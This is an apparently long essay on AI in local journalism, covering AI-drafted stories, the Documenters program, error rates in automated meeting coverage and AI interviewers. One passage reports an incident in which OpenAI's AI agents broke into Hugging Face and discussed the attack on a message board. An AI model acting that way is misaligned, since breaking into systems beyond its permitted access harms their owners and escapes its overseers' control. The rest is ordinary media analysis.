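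The article about the law director illustrates the worry. Dynamics of Writing, a journalism educator's blog, complained that it read like a copied press release and that a resignation for "personal reasons" deserved further reporting. There may have been nothing more to find. A hurried reporter could also have copied the release without AI.

Defenders can answer that reporters worked with rewrite desks for decades. The person on the desk could ask about whatever was missing, as Newman can now. Drown told The Washington Post that she still outlines her stories and decides what the news is. A reporter who outlines a story carefully will find many of its gaps before anyone starts writing. Gina Chua, who studies AI and journalism at the City University of New York, told Columbia Journalism Review that AI can plausibly write simple stories, and that the results are better when a person checks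 them.

This answer is convincing for a short item about a road closure. Quinn agrees there is a limit, and people still write most of the paper's in-depth stories. But a reporter may not know which kind of story she has until she tries to write it. A quota of four stories a day also gives her a reason to send in thin notes and move on.

Other newsrooms that use AI for monitoring still want journalists to write. At the Inquirer, finding items had taken 12 hours a week and left the editor little time to write and shape the newsletter's voice. Matt Boggie, the paper's chief product and technology officer, said the goal was to "support the news judgment of our teams" rather than automate the whole process through to the reader, according to Lenfest Institute's *The Philadelphia Inquirer didn’t appoint AI champions* (2026).

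Young reporters may have the most to lose, because they learn to judge a story partly by writing many routine ones. One applicant for a Cleveland reporting fellowship withdrew after learning that the job involved no writing. Quinn has since raised the idea of putting recent graduates on the rewrite desk to learn what makes a good story. That might work, but it also suggests that he thinks reporters learn something by turning notes into articles.

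### Where the saved time goes

Even if AI drafts are good enough, a newsroom doesn't have to give the saved hours back to its reporters. Quinn has said he doesn't want to cut jobs or even increase production, but the quota is hard to reconcile with his claim about production. Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, told the Post that AI could help a paper that wanted more content cheaply. He worried that Cleveland's readers would then know what had happened in their communities but not why it mattered.

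Quinn's case is better on jobs. Most of the newsroom's decline came before generative AI, and he says the tools bring in money that helps him keep staff. One of them turns the paper's podcasts into articles, which he said drew more than 10 million page views in 2025. A staff member answered that the "busy work" AI now does, such as transcribing and copyediting, "used to be someone else's job." Both may be right, because a paper can use software to help keep its remaining reporters after it has stopped paying for copy editors.

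In April, Cleveland.com began posting AI-generated cartoon videos, including one with a talking local skyscraper. "We're using AI because we don't have resources to do it any other way," Quinn wrote in an exchange that Mahadevan and Holan quoted in Poynter's newsletter. A publisher could use the same reasoning after any round of cuts. McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI after deep newsroom cuts, according to Editor and Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (2026). An editor can promise reporters an extra day in the field only as long as the owner keeps paying them.

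## The view that someone has to be in the room

Some people would object to an AI summary of a council meeting even if it had no errors, because they think someone should attend. The best-known group working on this principle is City Bureau, a nonprofit newsroom in Chicago. It runs a national network that trains and pays residents, called Documenters, to take notes at public meetings. Joshua Darr's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News* (2026), defends the same approach.

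Jody Chong, in *Why AI Will Never Replace Documenters*, writes that nearly a dozen people at one gathering of local news leaders asked her why the program still mattered now that AI can transcribe meetings. Chong is City Bureau's executive director. The case for attendance combines four claims, which are easier to judge separately:

- A person notices things that cameras miss.
- Officials behave differently when someone they know is watching.
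- Residents approach a person they recognise.
- Attending is a civic act that has value even if no article comes of it.

Researchers could test the claims about noticing, officials' conduct and residents' tips. The claim that attending has value in itself is a value judgement, although its defenders also make factual claims about how attending benefits those who do it.

### How the Documenters network works

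A local partner, often a nonprofit newsroom, runs each site. In Indianapolis, anyone 14 or older can join after an orientation, without journalism experience or a background check, according to Mirror Indy's *Indy Documenters FAQ*. The site pays $20 an hour for assignments of two to four hours, including time to review the notes. Documenters can't speak during public comment while on assignment.

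City Bureau's software collects meeting dates from government websites, and staff choose which meetings to cover. In its guide for organisers, City Bureau suggests giving weight to agencies that routinely fail to publish minutes or agendas. Residents apply for the assignments they want. Staff often send them in pairs, with one taking notes and the other posting live.

The notes follow a standard format, with a summary, follow-up questions and a detailed account. The Documenters template used in Indianapolis also has a checklist for things a transcript would leave out. Documenters record whether the room was accessible, whether officials were attentive and whether any decisions "seemed to be made in advance," and they can flag a possible violation of the open meetings law.

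Documenters have 24 hours to hand in their work. Staff then check it for errors, rate it from 1 (unpublishable) to 5, and pay for any extra time spent on revisions. An editor who wasn't at the meeting can check a name against the agenda, but can't easily verify a disputed remark unless someone recorded it.

Max Resnik writes in *Celebrating New Documenters Programs in New Mexico and North Carolina* that in June 2026 the Documenters Network was in 25 communities, had more than 6,000 Documenters and had covered more than 14,000 public meetings. The 6,000 probably includes many people who signed up and did little, because Navjot Heer gets a similar total in *Documenters Network 2025 Wrapped* by counting website accounts.

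### What a person can notice

The claim about noticing is strongest when a meeting isn't recorded. Chong writes that a significant number of local meetings still go unrecorded, and Documenters sometimes make the only audio recording. Even a recorded meeting can be hard to get into. Darr describes a Documenters manager in New Jersey who arrived at a county board meeting and found the doors locked, with no sign pointing to the right entrance. Newark's website at the time listed no upcoming events. The city published a full meeting calendar after months of coverage and some public pressure from Documenters.

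Other examples are weaker evidence that someone has to be there in person. In East Los Angeles, a sheriff's representative acknowledged that thieves had stripped copper wire from the station's phone lines, which had been down for two months. A Documenter wrote down the remark, a reporter followed it up, and the lines were working again a week after the story ran. In Kansas City, notes on contaminated vacant lots led to further reporting and then a soil-testing event. A woman there learned that the garden where she had grown food for 55 years had elevated lead levels.

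Both cases come from City Bureau's *Five Documenters Stories That Show Why Local Accountability Starts with Paying Attention* (2026). They are evidence for paying someone to follow routine meetings closely. But a good recording would have contained the same remarks, and software might have picked them out. City Bureau also lets Documenters cover meetings by livestream or phone, so it doesn't always require someone in the room.

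The best measurements come from Grand Rapids, Michigan, where *Bridging the Civic Information Gap* (Kelly, 2025) compared Documenters' notes with the official minutes of 46 meetings. According to a summary by Maria Dikcis, the notes were nearly 5,000 words shorter on average and slightly more readable. In one sample, none of the City Commission's minutes included what members of the public had said, while the Documenters at least summarised it.

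Minutes are easy to improve on, however, and software can also recover public comments from a recording. A fairer test today would be to send a Documenter to a recorded meeting, give the recording to a language model, and ask residents to compare the two accounts without knowing which was which.

### Officials and neighbours

Chong writes that government bodies respond differently when Documenters are present. She says officials at meetings of Chicago's Police District Councils, which Documenters cover regularly, see and acknowledge them. City Bureau's *Fundraising Messaging*, a page of advice on pitching such programs to donors, suggests the line "a single listener can change how officials behave." The claim is plausible, but a line suggested for fundraising isn't evidence for it.

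Darr supports the program but is more cautious. He writes that nobody knows whether officials feel more closely watched by a person in the room or by a camera and an AI transcript. The watchdog effect is the change in officials' conduct caused by the expectation that a reporter may find out what they do and publish it. Research on this effect mostly concerns the presence or loss of news coverage and doesn't compare a person with a camera.

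The network is also an imperfect example of officials being watched by someone they know, because it spreads assignments among many residents and Mirror Indy tells them they needn't announce themselves. A councillor can't react to a Documenter she takes for an ordinary member of the audience. A beat reporter who attends every fortnight is a much better example. City Bureau could test the claim by choosing at random which meetings of the same board to cover openly, then comparing how long members discussed each item or how much public comment they allowed.

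There is less evidence that residents approach Documenters with information. Culpepper got tips by attending meetings, but she was a full-time reporter. In Detroit, the newsroom Outlier Media and local Documenters acted on a resident's tip about people who had lost their homes in tax auctions. About 2,400 homes had sold for more than the tax owed, and a court ruling meant that the former owners might be able to claim the difference. Documenters phoned eligible owners and coached them through the claims process.

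That is an impressive use of a trained local network, and a summary of a council meeting would not have done the same. But Darr doesn't say that the tip came from someone who had met a Documenter at a meeting, and Chong mostly describes information moving the other way, from Documenters to their neighbours. A newsroom could easily test the claim by logging the source of each tip for a year.

### Attending as a civic act

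City Bureau mostly emphasizes participation. Eve Lacivita, its product director, writes that attending meetings builds residents' civic skills and that many Documenters have gone on to run for office or start news projects. She gives no figures, and people who sign up to attend zoning hearings were probably already more likely than most to run for office. City Bureau often gets several applications for one assignment, so it could test the effect by comparing the people it chose with similar applicants it turned down.

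Pay may also change who attends. People who speak at council meetings tend to be older, white, male and educated, and to own their homes, according to research that Yan and colleagues review. Twenty dollars an hour makes an evening at city hall more affordable for someone who would otherwise need to work. The German Marshall Fund's *Resident Journalists* reports that Documenters programs also prefer candidates from marginalised groups.

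Some civic benefits don't seem to require attendance. Yan and colleagues built VoicesView, a tool that finds public comments in meeting recordings, summarises them and links each statement in the summary to the comments behind it. They tested it with 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle. Before using the tool, 28% agreed that their voice was heard in local government, and afterwards 46% did. The share who correctly answered a question about council procedure rose from 53% to 74%.

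These are large changes from reading a few comments, though they may not last. The residents felt heard even though neither council had done anything new for them. The tool also worked only because other people had turned up to speak.

Supporters of attendance can accept all of this. Many people think citizens should serve on juries even if a panel of professionals could reach better verdicts. Someone can likewise believe that residents should watch their government in person even if software could give them the same information. Evidence about what people learn from attending can strengthen or weaken the case for paying people to attend, but it can't settle whether citizens ought to attend.

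### AI for the people who attend

City Bureau is committed to having people attend meetings, but it also uses AI. In October 2026 it announced the Contextualizer Brief, a short memo that helps Documenters prepare for a meeting. Someone covering a water board for the first time may spend the first half of the meeting working out who is speaking and what the acronyms mean. The brief covers the agency's background, its regular speakers, recent topics and likely jargon.

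A language model drafts the memo from earlier Documenters' notes, and human editors who know the material revise and finish it. City Bureau spent ten months designing the feature with Documenters and staff in Chicago, Detroit and Cleveland, according to its *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026). City Bureau had more than 15,000 sets of observations to draw on, far too many for an editor to search by hand before each meeting.

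The brief addresses a weakness of sending residents instead of a beat reporter. A Documenter on a first assignment may never have heard of the agency, and the brief can contain some of what a regular reporter would remember. It will be least useful for boards that Documenters have seldom covered, because there are few notes to base it on.

City Bureau won't use the same technology to replace Documenters because the notes are only one of the things it wants from the program. "The goal isn't a better transcript," Chong writes. She wants more residents who understand local government and can tell their neighbours what to do about a decision. Even perfect AI notes wouldn't achieve that if residents stayed home. Lacivita is open to AI that lightens the editing, drafts translations or finds national trends across thousands of notes, since residents would still attend the meetings.

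### Darr's case against efficiency

Darr objects to newsrooms using AI mainly to do their existing work faster. He thinks they will also repeat the faults in that work, such as too much crime coverage of poor neighbourhoods and too little practical help in dealing with government. One of his examples is the Brainerd Dispatch in Minnesota, which developed tools to write stories from police blotters. The newspaper hoped to free reporters to add detail, but Darr expects the main result to be more crime news.

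His other example is a Michigan public radio station that built a searchable database of council transcripts so its staff could attend fewer meetings. Darr worries that reporters will find only what they thought to search for. Newer tools that rank every item in a transcript, like the Philadelphia Inquirer's, partly solve this problem, but they don't help when a city cancels a meeting without notice or never posts the video.

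Darr proposes that newsrooms start with residents' observations and use AI to organise and share them. To test this, he uploaded Documenters' notes from 100 meetings in the Cleveland area to ChatGPT and told it to use no other source. He then asked both this version, which he called DocGPT, and ordinary ChatGPT how to get more time to fix a building code violation.

Ordinary ChatGPT described the official procedure. DocGPT's first piece of advice was to attend the hearing, because the board had denied many appeals when the owner didn't appear. It also suggested bringing repair estimates and photographs of work already done. A homeowner would want this advice and is unlikely to find it on a city website.

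But DocGPT left out the 30-day deadline and the filing address, both of which ordinary ChatGPT gave. A homeowner who relied on DocGPT alone might file too late to get a hearing. Darr also writes that ordinary ChatGPT didn't mention financial difficulties, although the answer in his appendix lists "financial constraints" among the possible reasons for an extension.

Darr calls the results preliminary and anecdotal. He published one question about one city and didn't ask officials whether the advice was right. The test also can't show that attendance matters, because he compared the notes with public websites and news, not with transcripts. A chatbot with transcripts of the same hearings might have noticed that absent owners tend to lose. The experiment is better evidence that records of what boards actually do are useful, whether a person or a machine makes them.

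### Cost and reach

The main objection is that nobody can pay people to attend every public meeting. In 2025 the network published 3,253 assignments and paid Documenters a little over $369,000, according to Heer. That is about $113 per assignment, not counting the staff who choose the meetings and edit the notes. City Bureau says staff are always the largest cost.

Its sample budget for a new site assumes one and a half employees and three meetings a week, with two Documenters working four hours each at every meeting. At $20 an hour, the Documenters would cost about $25,000 a year, or $160 a meeting. If the staff cost $90,000 a year, the total would be nearly $740 a meeting. That would fall if the same staff could handle more meetings.

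A bigger problem is how few meetings the network covers. Bash estimates that there are 90,000 or so local government bodies. If each met once a month, they would hold more than a million meetings a year, and the network's 2025 assignments would amount to about 0.3% of them. Some sites also don't last. A Philadelphia Documenters page lists four as "in hibernation," including Fresno and Spokane.

Supporters can reply that software can follow the meetings with good recordings, while people attend those without them and those where a major decision is due. This is sensible, but staff can't always tell in advance which meeting will matter. The day after San Diego voters narrowly rejected a sales tax in 2024, a Documenter at a library board meeting noted that the libraries now faced 10% cuts. The measure's description had mentioned infrastructure but not libraries, and Darr thinks knowing about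 the cuts might have changed some votes.

The costs look better for a single small town. A public radio station in northern Minnesota is starting a similar program in Deer River, which has lost its newspaper. Sarah Bignall explained in MPR News' *One year after public radio funding cuts, stations turning to grants* (2026) that the station couldn't keep hiring reporters. Paying a resident $80 a meeting to cover a council's 24 meetings a year would cost $1,920. The cheapest Daily News franchise costs $3,588 a year and could cover many more subjects, but the resident could go to meetings that nobody records. The town would still need someone to train the resident and edit the notes, which is easier if a nearby radio station or newspaper already has an editor.

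## How well AI reports a recorded meeting

A full recording of a council meeting gives software nearly the same words that a reporter in the room would hear. Turning them into an article takes eight steps. The software has to find the video, transcribe it, identify the speakers, divide the transcript into agenda items and attach each item's documents. It then ranks the items by news value, drafts a story and checks the quotations.

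Each step uses the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can easily reach the published article. If every step handled an item correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes were unrelated, about a third of the items would have at least one error. Real mistakes are often related, which can lower or raise that share. Checking the agenda can correct a name that the transcription got wrong, while a bad microphone causes problems at nearly every step.

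### From the video to a named speaker

Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, collected recordings of more than 25,000 city council meetings from 115 California cities to study who speaks at them. They searched the cities' own websites as well as YouTube, because YouTube alone would have left out many meetings. The smallest city in their sample has about 31,000 people. Smaller towns may have worse microphones, so software could make more mistakes there than it did in this study.

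Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribed the recordings. Models like this are good at common phrases such as "public hearing" and worse at local surnames and street names. They may also confuse "fifteen" with "fifty." Software can often correct a name by comparing it with the agenda. A wrong number is harder to catch, because $15,000 and $50,000 are both ordinary amounts for a council to spend.

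The next step is speaker labelling, which matches each part of the transcript to its speaker. A second program compares the voices and gives each one a number, but it often gives one person two numbers and sometimes gives two people the same number. Martin and Venugopal then asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to work out the speakers' names from the transcript. This is possible because most members of the public introduce themselves, and the clerk may call them by name.

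To check the model, two research assistants labelled 1,300 speakers by hand. They and the model both found a name for 960 of them, and the surnames matched exactly 74% of the time. In 125 cases the two names were completely different. In 86% of those cases, the name the model gave appeared elsewhere in the transcript, so it had probably attributed one real person's words to another rather than invented a name. For a newspaper, this might be worse than an invented name, because it could report that a real resident opposed a new school when she didn't.

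If a clerk calls the next speaker while the last one is still finishing, software can attach the name to the wrong person.

The assistants also worked from the transcripts, without the video, so some of the disagreements may be the assistants' mistakes. Martin and Venugopal reviewed ten cases in which the model had called someone an official and an assistant had called them a member of the public, and found no clear error by the model. They had told the model to use only names from the transcript. A newsroom can do better by supplying a list of expected speakers, as Locunity does, which should fix most of the officials' names but won't help with a resident who decides to speak halfway through the meeting.

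### Dividing the meeting into items

Gemini 3 Flash also divided each meeting into the issues the council discussed. For each issue, it gave a short summary, the start and end times, whether the public commented and the result of any vote. It also had to label whether the vote was final. Many councils vote on an ordinance twice, and the first vote only introduces it. A summary that treats the first vote as final will report a law that doesn't exist yet. Civic Sunlight made a similar mistake about the sports field in Concord.

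Public comments are hard to separate from the rest of a meeting. A developer explaining a building plan isn't speaking as a member of the public, but she may sit in the same seats and use the same microphone. Residents also speak at formal hearings on particular proposals, where they sound much as they do in the open comment period. A stock phrase usually introduces that period, but it varies by city, and often nobody announces the end.

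*PUBLICSPEAK* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding these comments. The team, which includes Dustin Dwyer of Michigan Public, saw the comments as leads for local reporters who can no longer attend every meeting. They found that a language model trained to classify individual remarks did not account for where in the meeting each remark came, while a generative model relied too much on the meeting's structure.

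PublicSpeak combines the two models' answers with rules about how meetings work. Three of the rules are based on how people usually speak at meetings. Officials speak often, while members of the public speak less often but at greater length. The system gives every statement a value between 0 and 1. Suppose it gives 0.9 to the statement that a remark falls within the comment period, and 0.8 to the statement that the speaker is a member of the public. The rule that joins them adds the two values and subtracts 1, then pushes the value for "this is a public comment" towards at least 0.7. The system learns a weight for each rule from examples, so strong evidence from the wording can outweigh the rule.

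The researchers tested the method on 30,000 remarks from seven cities, four of them in Michigan. It improved on the best earlier methods by 10% on average and by up to 40%. That is good progress, but an editor can't tell from it how many comments the system will miss. The researchers also chose cities that regularly publish their videos, and the method uses phrases specific to each city. Someone would have to find those phrases for every new town, or get another model to do it reliably.

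### Votes and amendments

Software can attribute a vote to the wrong member in several ways. At a roll call, the clerk reads out names and members answer with a single syllable, which leaves very little audio for identifying each speaker. If the software misses one answer, it may match the next ones to the wrong names. In a voice vote, the recording may contain a "no" without showing who said it. Some councils show the result on a screen, so the transcript may not contain it.

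Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well AI reports votes. Martin and Venugopal found that 87% of council votes were unanimous, so a program that wrote "unanimous" after every vote would be right 87% of the time but wrong about every split vote. They checked the model's vote counts in seven meetings and reported high agreement, but seven average meetings have about 40 votes, and only five or six of those are split. Zoning and land use had the highest share of close votes, so the votes that are hardest to check this way include many of the ones residents care most about.

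*VotIE* (Evans, Silvano and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of extracting votes from 120 sets of written minutes from six Portuguese municipalities. Minutes are easier to use than recordings because a clerk has already recorded who voted for what. The study measured performance with F1, a score that combines how much of the right information a system finds with how much of its output is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64% when it had to mark exactly the right words, and about 80% when its answer only had to overlap with them.

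Of the model's 601 errors, 388 were disagreements with the human annotators about which phrases belonged to a vote. It marked 243 phrases that they hadn't and missed 145 that they had. In another 206 cases, it found the right phrase but started or stopped at the wrong word, which wouldn't matter much to a reader. It found the right phrase but gave it the wrong role, such as listing an opponent as a supporter, only seven times.

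A smaller model trained on minutes from the same towns made only 124 errors. But when the researchers tested another trained model on six towns it hadn't seen, Gemini did better in all of them. In the hardest town, Gemini scored 64% and the trained model 31%, counting overlaps. Performance on unseen towns matters for a service that wants to cover thousands of councils, since it can't train a separate model on each. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and Evans and colleagues expected that larger ones might do better. They still recommend these systems as tools for journalists, because a wrongly reported vote can damage a politician's reputation.

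Once the software identifies which item the council is discussing, it can attach the staff report or the proposed ordinance. These documents give the correct spelling of names, the exact address and the cost. They can also introduce new errors, because they predate the meeting.

Suppose a staff report recommends letting a developer build six storeys. During the debate, a council member proposes reducing the height to four, and the others agree. Twenty minutes later the council votes for "the motion as amended." Software that takes the height from the staff report will say the council approved six storeys, and its link to an official document will make the mistake look well sourced. A model that reads the whole discussion can get the height right. The final ordinance would confirm it, but the city may not post it until after the story has run.

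### Deciding what is news

A council meeting produces far more decisions than a newspaper can report. Spangher, Ferrara and colleagues (2023) studied this with older language models in *Tracking the Newsworthiness of Public Documents*. They looked for San Francisco Chronicle stories about 13,089 proposals that came before the city's Board of Supervisors over ten years. The Chronicle had covered 1,105 of them, about 8%. At a typical meeting, it covered one to three of the 50 or 60 proposals.

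They then tried to predict which proposals the Chronicle would cover. The length of discussion was a useful clue, since the board spent an average of 7.7 minutes on proposals that the newspaper covered and 2.1 minutes on the others. A model given only the text of each proposal had an F1 score of 16%. Adding what officials said about the proposal at the meeting raised the score to 24%, and adding public comments raised it to 25%.

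Those scores are low, but the system did much better when journalists judged it directly. It identified policies they considered newsworthy with an F1 of 68%, and they judged its recommendations more helpful in 84% of comparisons. Part of the difference may be that the Chronicle had left out proposals journalists would have liked to see covered, in which case some of the system's apparent mistakes were good story ideas.

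The method also learns a newspaper's habits, including bad ones. Proposals with words like "contract," "lawsuit" and "settlement" were less likely to get a story. A model trained on this coverage would tend to rank a legal settlement low, even if the city was paying to end a case about police misconduct. Journalists also told the researchers that councils sometimes put important policies on the consent calendar. A system that uses discussion time as a clue will tend to miss those policies.

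Newsrooms can now avoid some of this by telling a language model what they are looking for, as the Philadelphia Inquirer does. An editor who wants more stories about settlements can ask the model to look for them, but must first think to ask.

### Writing the story and checking the quotations

A model can also make mistakes when it turns a correct transcript into a story. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for finding errors in summaries of conversations, lists several kinds. A summary may attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, change its meaning, put events in the wrong order or include something that nobody said. For example, if residents object to a plan at a council meeting and the council then changes it, a summary that reverses these events will make it look as though their objections had no effect.

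The framework also counts it as an error when a summary adds an explanation from outside the conversation. Reporters add such explanations all the time, and a story about a rezoning would be hard to follow without them, but nobody can check them against the recording. If the model adds that the council rejected a similar plan two years ago, an editor needs to find out where that came from.

DIAL-SUMMER tests conversations between one person and an AI assistant, which are much simpler than a council meeting, so its list of errors is more useful to a newsroom than any error rate it could give. Editors can also learn what to look for from published lists of mistakes, such as *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running record of AI errors at news organisations. But they can't work out how common the errors are from these lists without knowing how many articles had none.

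Quotations are the easiest part of a draft to check automatically. A program can search the transcript for the exact words and reject any quotation it doesn't find. This should catch most invented quotations, including the altered ones that Cleveland's editors complained about. It won't catch transcription errors or quotations attributed to the wrong speaker, because the quoted words still match the transcript.

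Some AI outlets use another model as a checker. At Redazione Zero in Italy, separate AI agents check the articles and block any that seem wrong, according to Kahn. This can catch a draft that contradicts its source. But if the checker uses the same faulty transcript as the model that wrote the draft, it will probably miss errors that came from the transcript.

A person can check quotations better by playing the relevant parts of the recording. If the draft links to the right moments, checking ten quotations might take 20 minutes. Finding omissions takes longer. An editor can compare the draft with the agenda to see whether it skipped an item, but that won't reveal whether it left out a surprising remark made during a dull discussion.

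### A three-hour meeting in numbers

The average meeting in Martin and Venugopal's sample lasted three hours. The table shows what software would have to handle at a meeting like that. It uses an assumed speaking rate of 150 words a minute and a hypothetical transcription error rate of 5% of words. The other figures come from the California study.

| Part of the meeting | Amount | What could go wrong |
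|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | About 27,000 | 1,350 wrong words |
| Speakers | 34, about half of them members of the public | About three with a completely different name from the one a person would give them |
| Issues | 13 or 14, half of them with public comment | A discussion reported as a decision |
| Votes | About six | An error in the one vote that isn't unanimous |

Most of the wrong words would be harmless. If only one in a hundred changed a name, an amount or the meaning of a sentence, there would still be about 13 such errors, roughly one per issue.

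A published story uses only a small part of the transcript, which reduces the risk. About 10% of the speakers in the California test had completely different names in the two sets of labels. If all of those were the model's mistakes, and each was independent of the others, about one in four stories that quote three people would have at least one name wrong. That is far too many for a newspaper. But if the story covers one issue, an editor would need only a few minutes to check three names and a vote, so even a short review would make a big difference.

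Citizen Portal says it can produce 24,000 articles a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 2,000 hours of work a day, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

### The Pittsburgh headline test

David Xia and Chris Maury (2026) tested whether language models could find the news in local government meetings about as well as a journalist. They divided nine Pittsburgh meetings from April 2025 into 122 segments matching agenda items. Three models produced headlines from this material, and the researchers compared these headlines with those in a journalist's weekly reports for InformUp, a local news outlet.

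Readers saw two headlines at a time and chose the one they had a stronger opinion about. The researchers ranked the headlines using 7,244 comparisons from 376 responses, collected over four weekly rounds. Two of the three models ranked above the journalist.

The best model found 55.6% of the three topics readers cared about most, and the journalist found 47.2%. An average meeting had about 14 segments, so picking three at random would find about 22% of the top three. If the model and the journalist each had three picks, both did much better than chance, though each still missed roughly half of the readers' top topics.

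The difference between them is small. The two percentages match 20 out of 36 and 17 out of 36. If the researchers counted that way, the model led by three topics, which could easily be luck. The study also had only one journalist, and another might have beaten all three models or lost to all of them.

The question that readers answered is a bigger problem. A headline can provoke a strong opinion without being important or true. "Council to cut park hours" would probably beat "Council approves water main contract," even if the contract cost every household more. A journalist may include the contract because residents ought to know about it, but under this test that would be a poor choice. Reader interest is worth measuring because newspapers want people to read their stories, but it isn't the same as news judgment.

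Nobody scored the headlines for accuracy. A model could have gained votes by reporting a proposal as a decision, since people tend to care more about something that has happened. The study therefore can't show that the models' headlines were fit to publish.

People also matched the transcripts to the agenda items, so the models didn't have to do one of the steps where automated coverage can go wrong. This was reasonable for a study of headlines, but a town that wanted the same results without staff would need software to do the matching too. However, the models are now old, and current ones would probably write better headlines and make fewer mistakes.

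Maury has a connection to InformUp, the outlet in the comparison. Xia's *LLMs for Extracting Agenda Items from City Council Meetings*, an earlier poster about the project, lists Maury under both Carnegie Mellon University and InformUp. This could bias the result either way. InformUp might like its journalist to do well, but it could also benefit from cheaper coverage, and Xia asks in the poster whether language models could make coverage of public meetings more affordable.

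Given those limits, the study is decent evidence that a model can suggest topics to a reporter. A reporter who looked at both lists would presumably find more of what readers care about than with either alone, depending on how much the lists overlapped. It would be cheap to repeat the study with several journalists, current models and someone checking every headline against the video.

### A scoop from a caption stream

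In August 2026, RuntimeWire, an AI outlet that covers technology companies, reported on a conference talk before the journalists in the audience did. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI spoke about an incident in which its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and revealed that the agents had discussed the attack on a message board. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference. Wired, which did, admitted in a passage quoted on Talking Biz News that RuntimeWire had beaten it by more than three hours.

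RuntimeWire's founder, Ryan Merket, found the transcript himself. On X, he noticed a photograph that OpenAI's president had posted from the conference, which contained a QR code for the live captions, according to Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* Merket followed the code, captured the transcript and gave it to his AI system. The agents checked it against official materials and earlier records of the incident, then wrote and edited the story.

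Software wrote the story, but Merket made the most important news judgment. He told Kahn that he himself had decided that the disclosure was newsworthy, and he also judged that the public record was strong enough to publish. He already had a good idea of the story's value because he knew that reporters in the audience were after it too. The first version went online about six minutes after he submitted the transcript, but that doesn't include the time he spent finding it.

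Gizmodo called the writing flat and mechanical. But in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*, Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, found the story clear, comprehensive and better than many technology stories written by people. He said he wouldn't have been able to tell that AI had written it.

RuntimeWire also discards most of what its system writes. By Merket's count, it published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day, which was 2.3% of the stories written. The site costs him around $100 a day to run, or about $5 per published article. Merket puts his own name on all of them and says he is responsible for fixing any that are wrong. He can't be reading them all closely, though. He told Wired that he once published more than 80 articles in a week while camping, using only his phone.

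A local outlet could use the same method wherever a council provides live captions. It could publish the result of a vote before the members left the building, at a cost of a few dollars. Speed matters less on this beat, because there is usually no competing reporter and most residents can wait until morning to read about a rezoning.

Merket's work before the agents started would be harder to copy for a council meeting. OpenAI's talk was about a famous incident, and the company's president was promoting it online. But a council's most important decision of the evening may be an item that nobody mentions by name, and an editor who runs the site from another state may not recognise it. The captions also contained only what OpenAI had chosen to tell the audience. RuntimeWire could report that the agents had used a message board, but a reporter in the hall could have asked the speakers afterwards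 why the company hadn't noticed.

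## Whether officials will answer a machine's questions

A meeting recording contains answers only to the questions people asked there. Arizona Luminaria, for example, had to ask Tucson's mayor what she had understood about Project Blue.

A reporter has several jobs in an interview like that. She has to get access, which may mean persuading a busy mayor to return a call. She has to choose a question that the documents raise and only the mayor can answer. If the mayor replies that she knew about "a project," the reporter has to notice the evasion and ask which project. If the mayor won't talk, the reporter needs a way to put pressure on the mayor, such as printing the refusal or asking again in front of voters.

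An AI agent may fail at any of these jobs because the model isn't good enough or because the official won't talk to it. Developers can address only the first problem, by improving the model. Choosing questions, noticing evasions and following up depend mostly on the model's skill, while getting access depends mostly on the official's consent. Refusing to talk has consequences for the official only if the agent has an audience the official cares about.

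### Choosing questions and hearing evasions

Choosing the questions is probably the easiest part for a model. It can read a 400-page packet and list what is left unexplained, such as who would pay for a new road if the developer went bankrupt. A reporter can then ask those questions herself, so the newsroom benefits even if no official agrees to speak to software.

Early research found that models did much worse once a conversation was under way. *NewsInterview* (Spangher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 40,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, gave a language model the beginning of an interview, and asked it to write the next question. The model's question had the same motive as the real journalist's only about 5% of the time, compared with 35% for a former journalist doing the same task. This gap suggests that the model often missed what the interviewer was trying to find out. There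 is often more than one good question to ask next, though, and even the former journalist came up with nearly the same question as the interviewer only 8% of the time.

The model asked more follow-up questions than human interviewers did, but it returned less often to the main points of the interview. An experienced official could exploit this by mentioning a side issue and letting the model pursue it until time ran out. The model also almost never acknowledged an answer, while human interviewers did in about 9% of their turns. A short acknowledgment can encourage a nervous person to continue.

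The researchers then built a game in which one model interviewed another. The model playing the source had a list of facts and one of eight personalities, such as anxious, defensive or adversarial. After each question, the game identified the relevant facts and rated the source's comfort on a five-point scale. It then randomly chose what share of those facts the source would reveal, and more comfortable sources tended to reveal more.

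The best interviewer, GPT-4o, obtained 50% of the facts from sources who sometimes withheld information but never lied. Its score hardly changed when the researchers made the sources' comfort irrelevant, which suggests that it had gained little from putting them at ease. When sources held nothing back, it obtained 84%, so most of the facts it had missed were ones the sources had withheld.

But a simulated source is a poor substitute for a mayor. To check the game, five people, two of them professional journalists, played the source and rated how far the interviewer had persuaded them. Their ratings matched the model's moderately well (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation rose to 0.68 without the adversarial personalities, so the game seems least realistic for the sources who most resemble an official with something to hide. The study also doesn't report how well a human reporter does at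 the same game, so it's hard to say whether 50% is bad.

Those models are now very old, but later tests also found gaps. In *LLMREI* (2025), a chatbot interviewed people about what they needed from a piece of software. About half of its questions built strongly on earlier answers. It fully drew out 61% of the requirements in the test scenarios, partly drew out another 13%, and missed the rest, even though software customers have good reason to be helpful.

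Software can easily catch an incomplete answer when the acceptable answers are listed in advance. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes that developers can instruct one to ask again when a respondent says only "Liberal" and the choices are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal." Politicians' evasions are harder to catch because they usually sound complete. A city manager might say that the city takes water safety very seriously without saying whether the water is safe. The review found the evidence on the quality of AI follow-up questions inconclusive.

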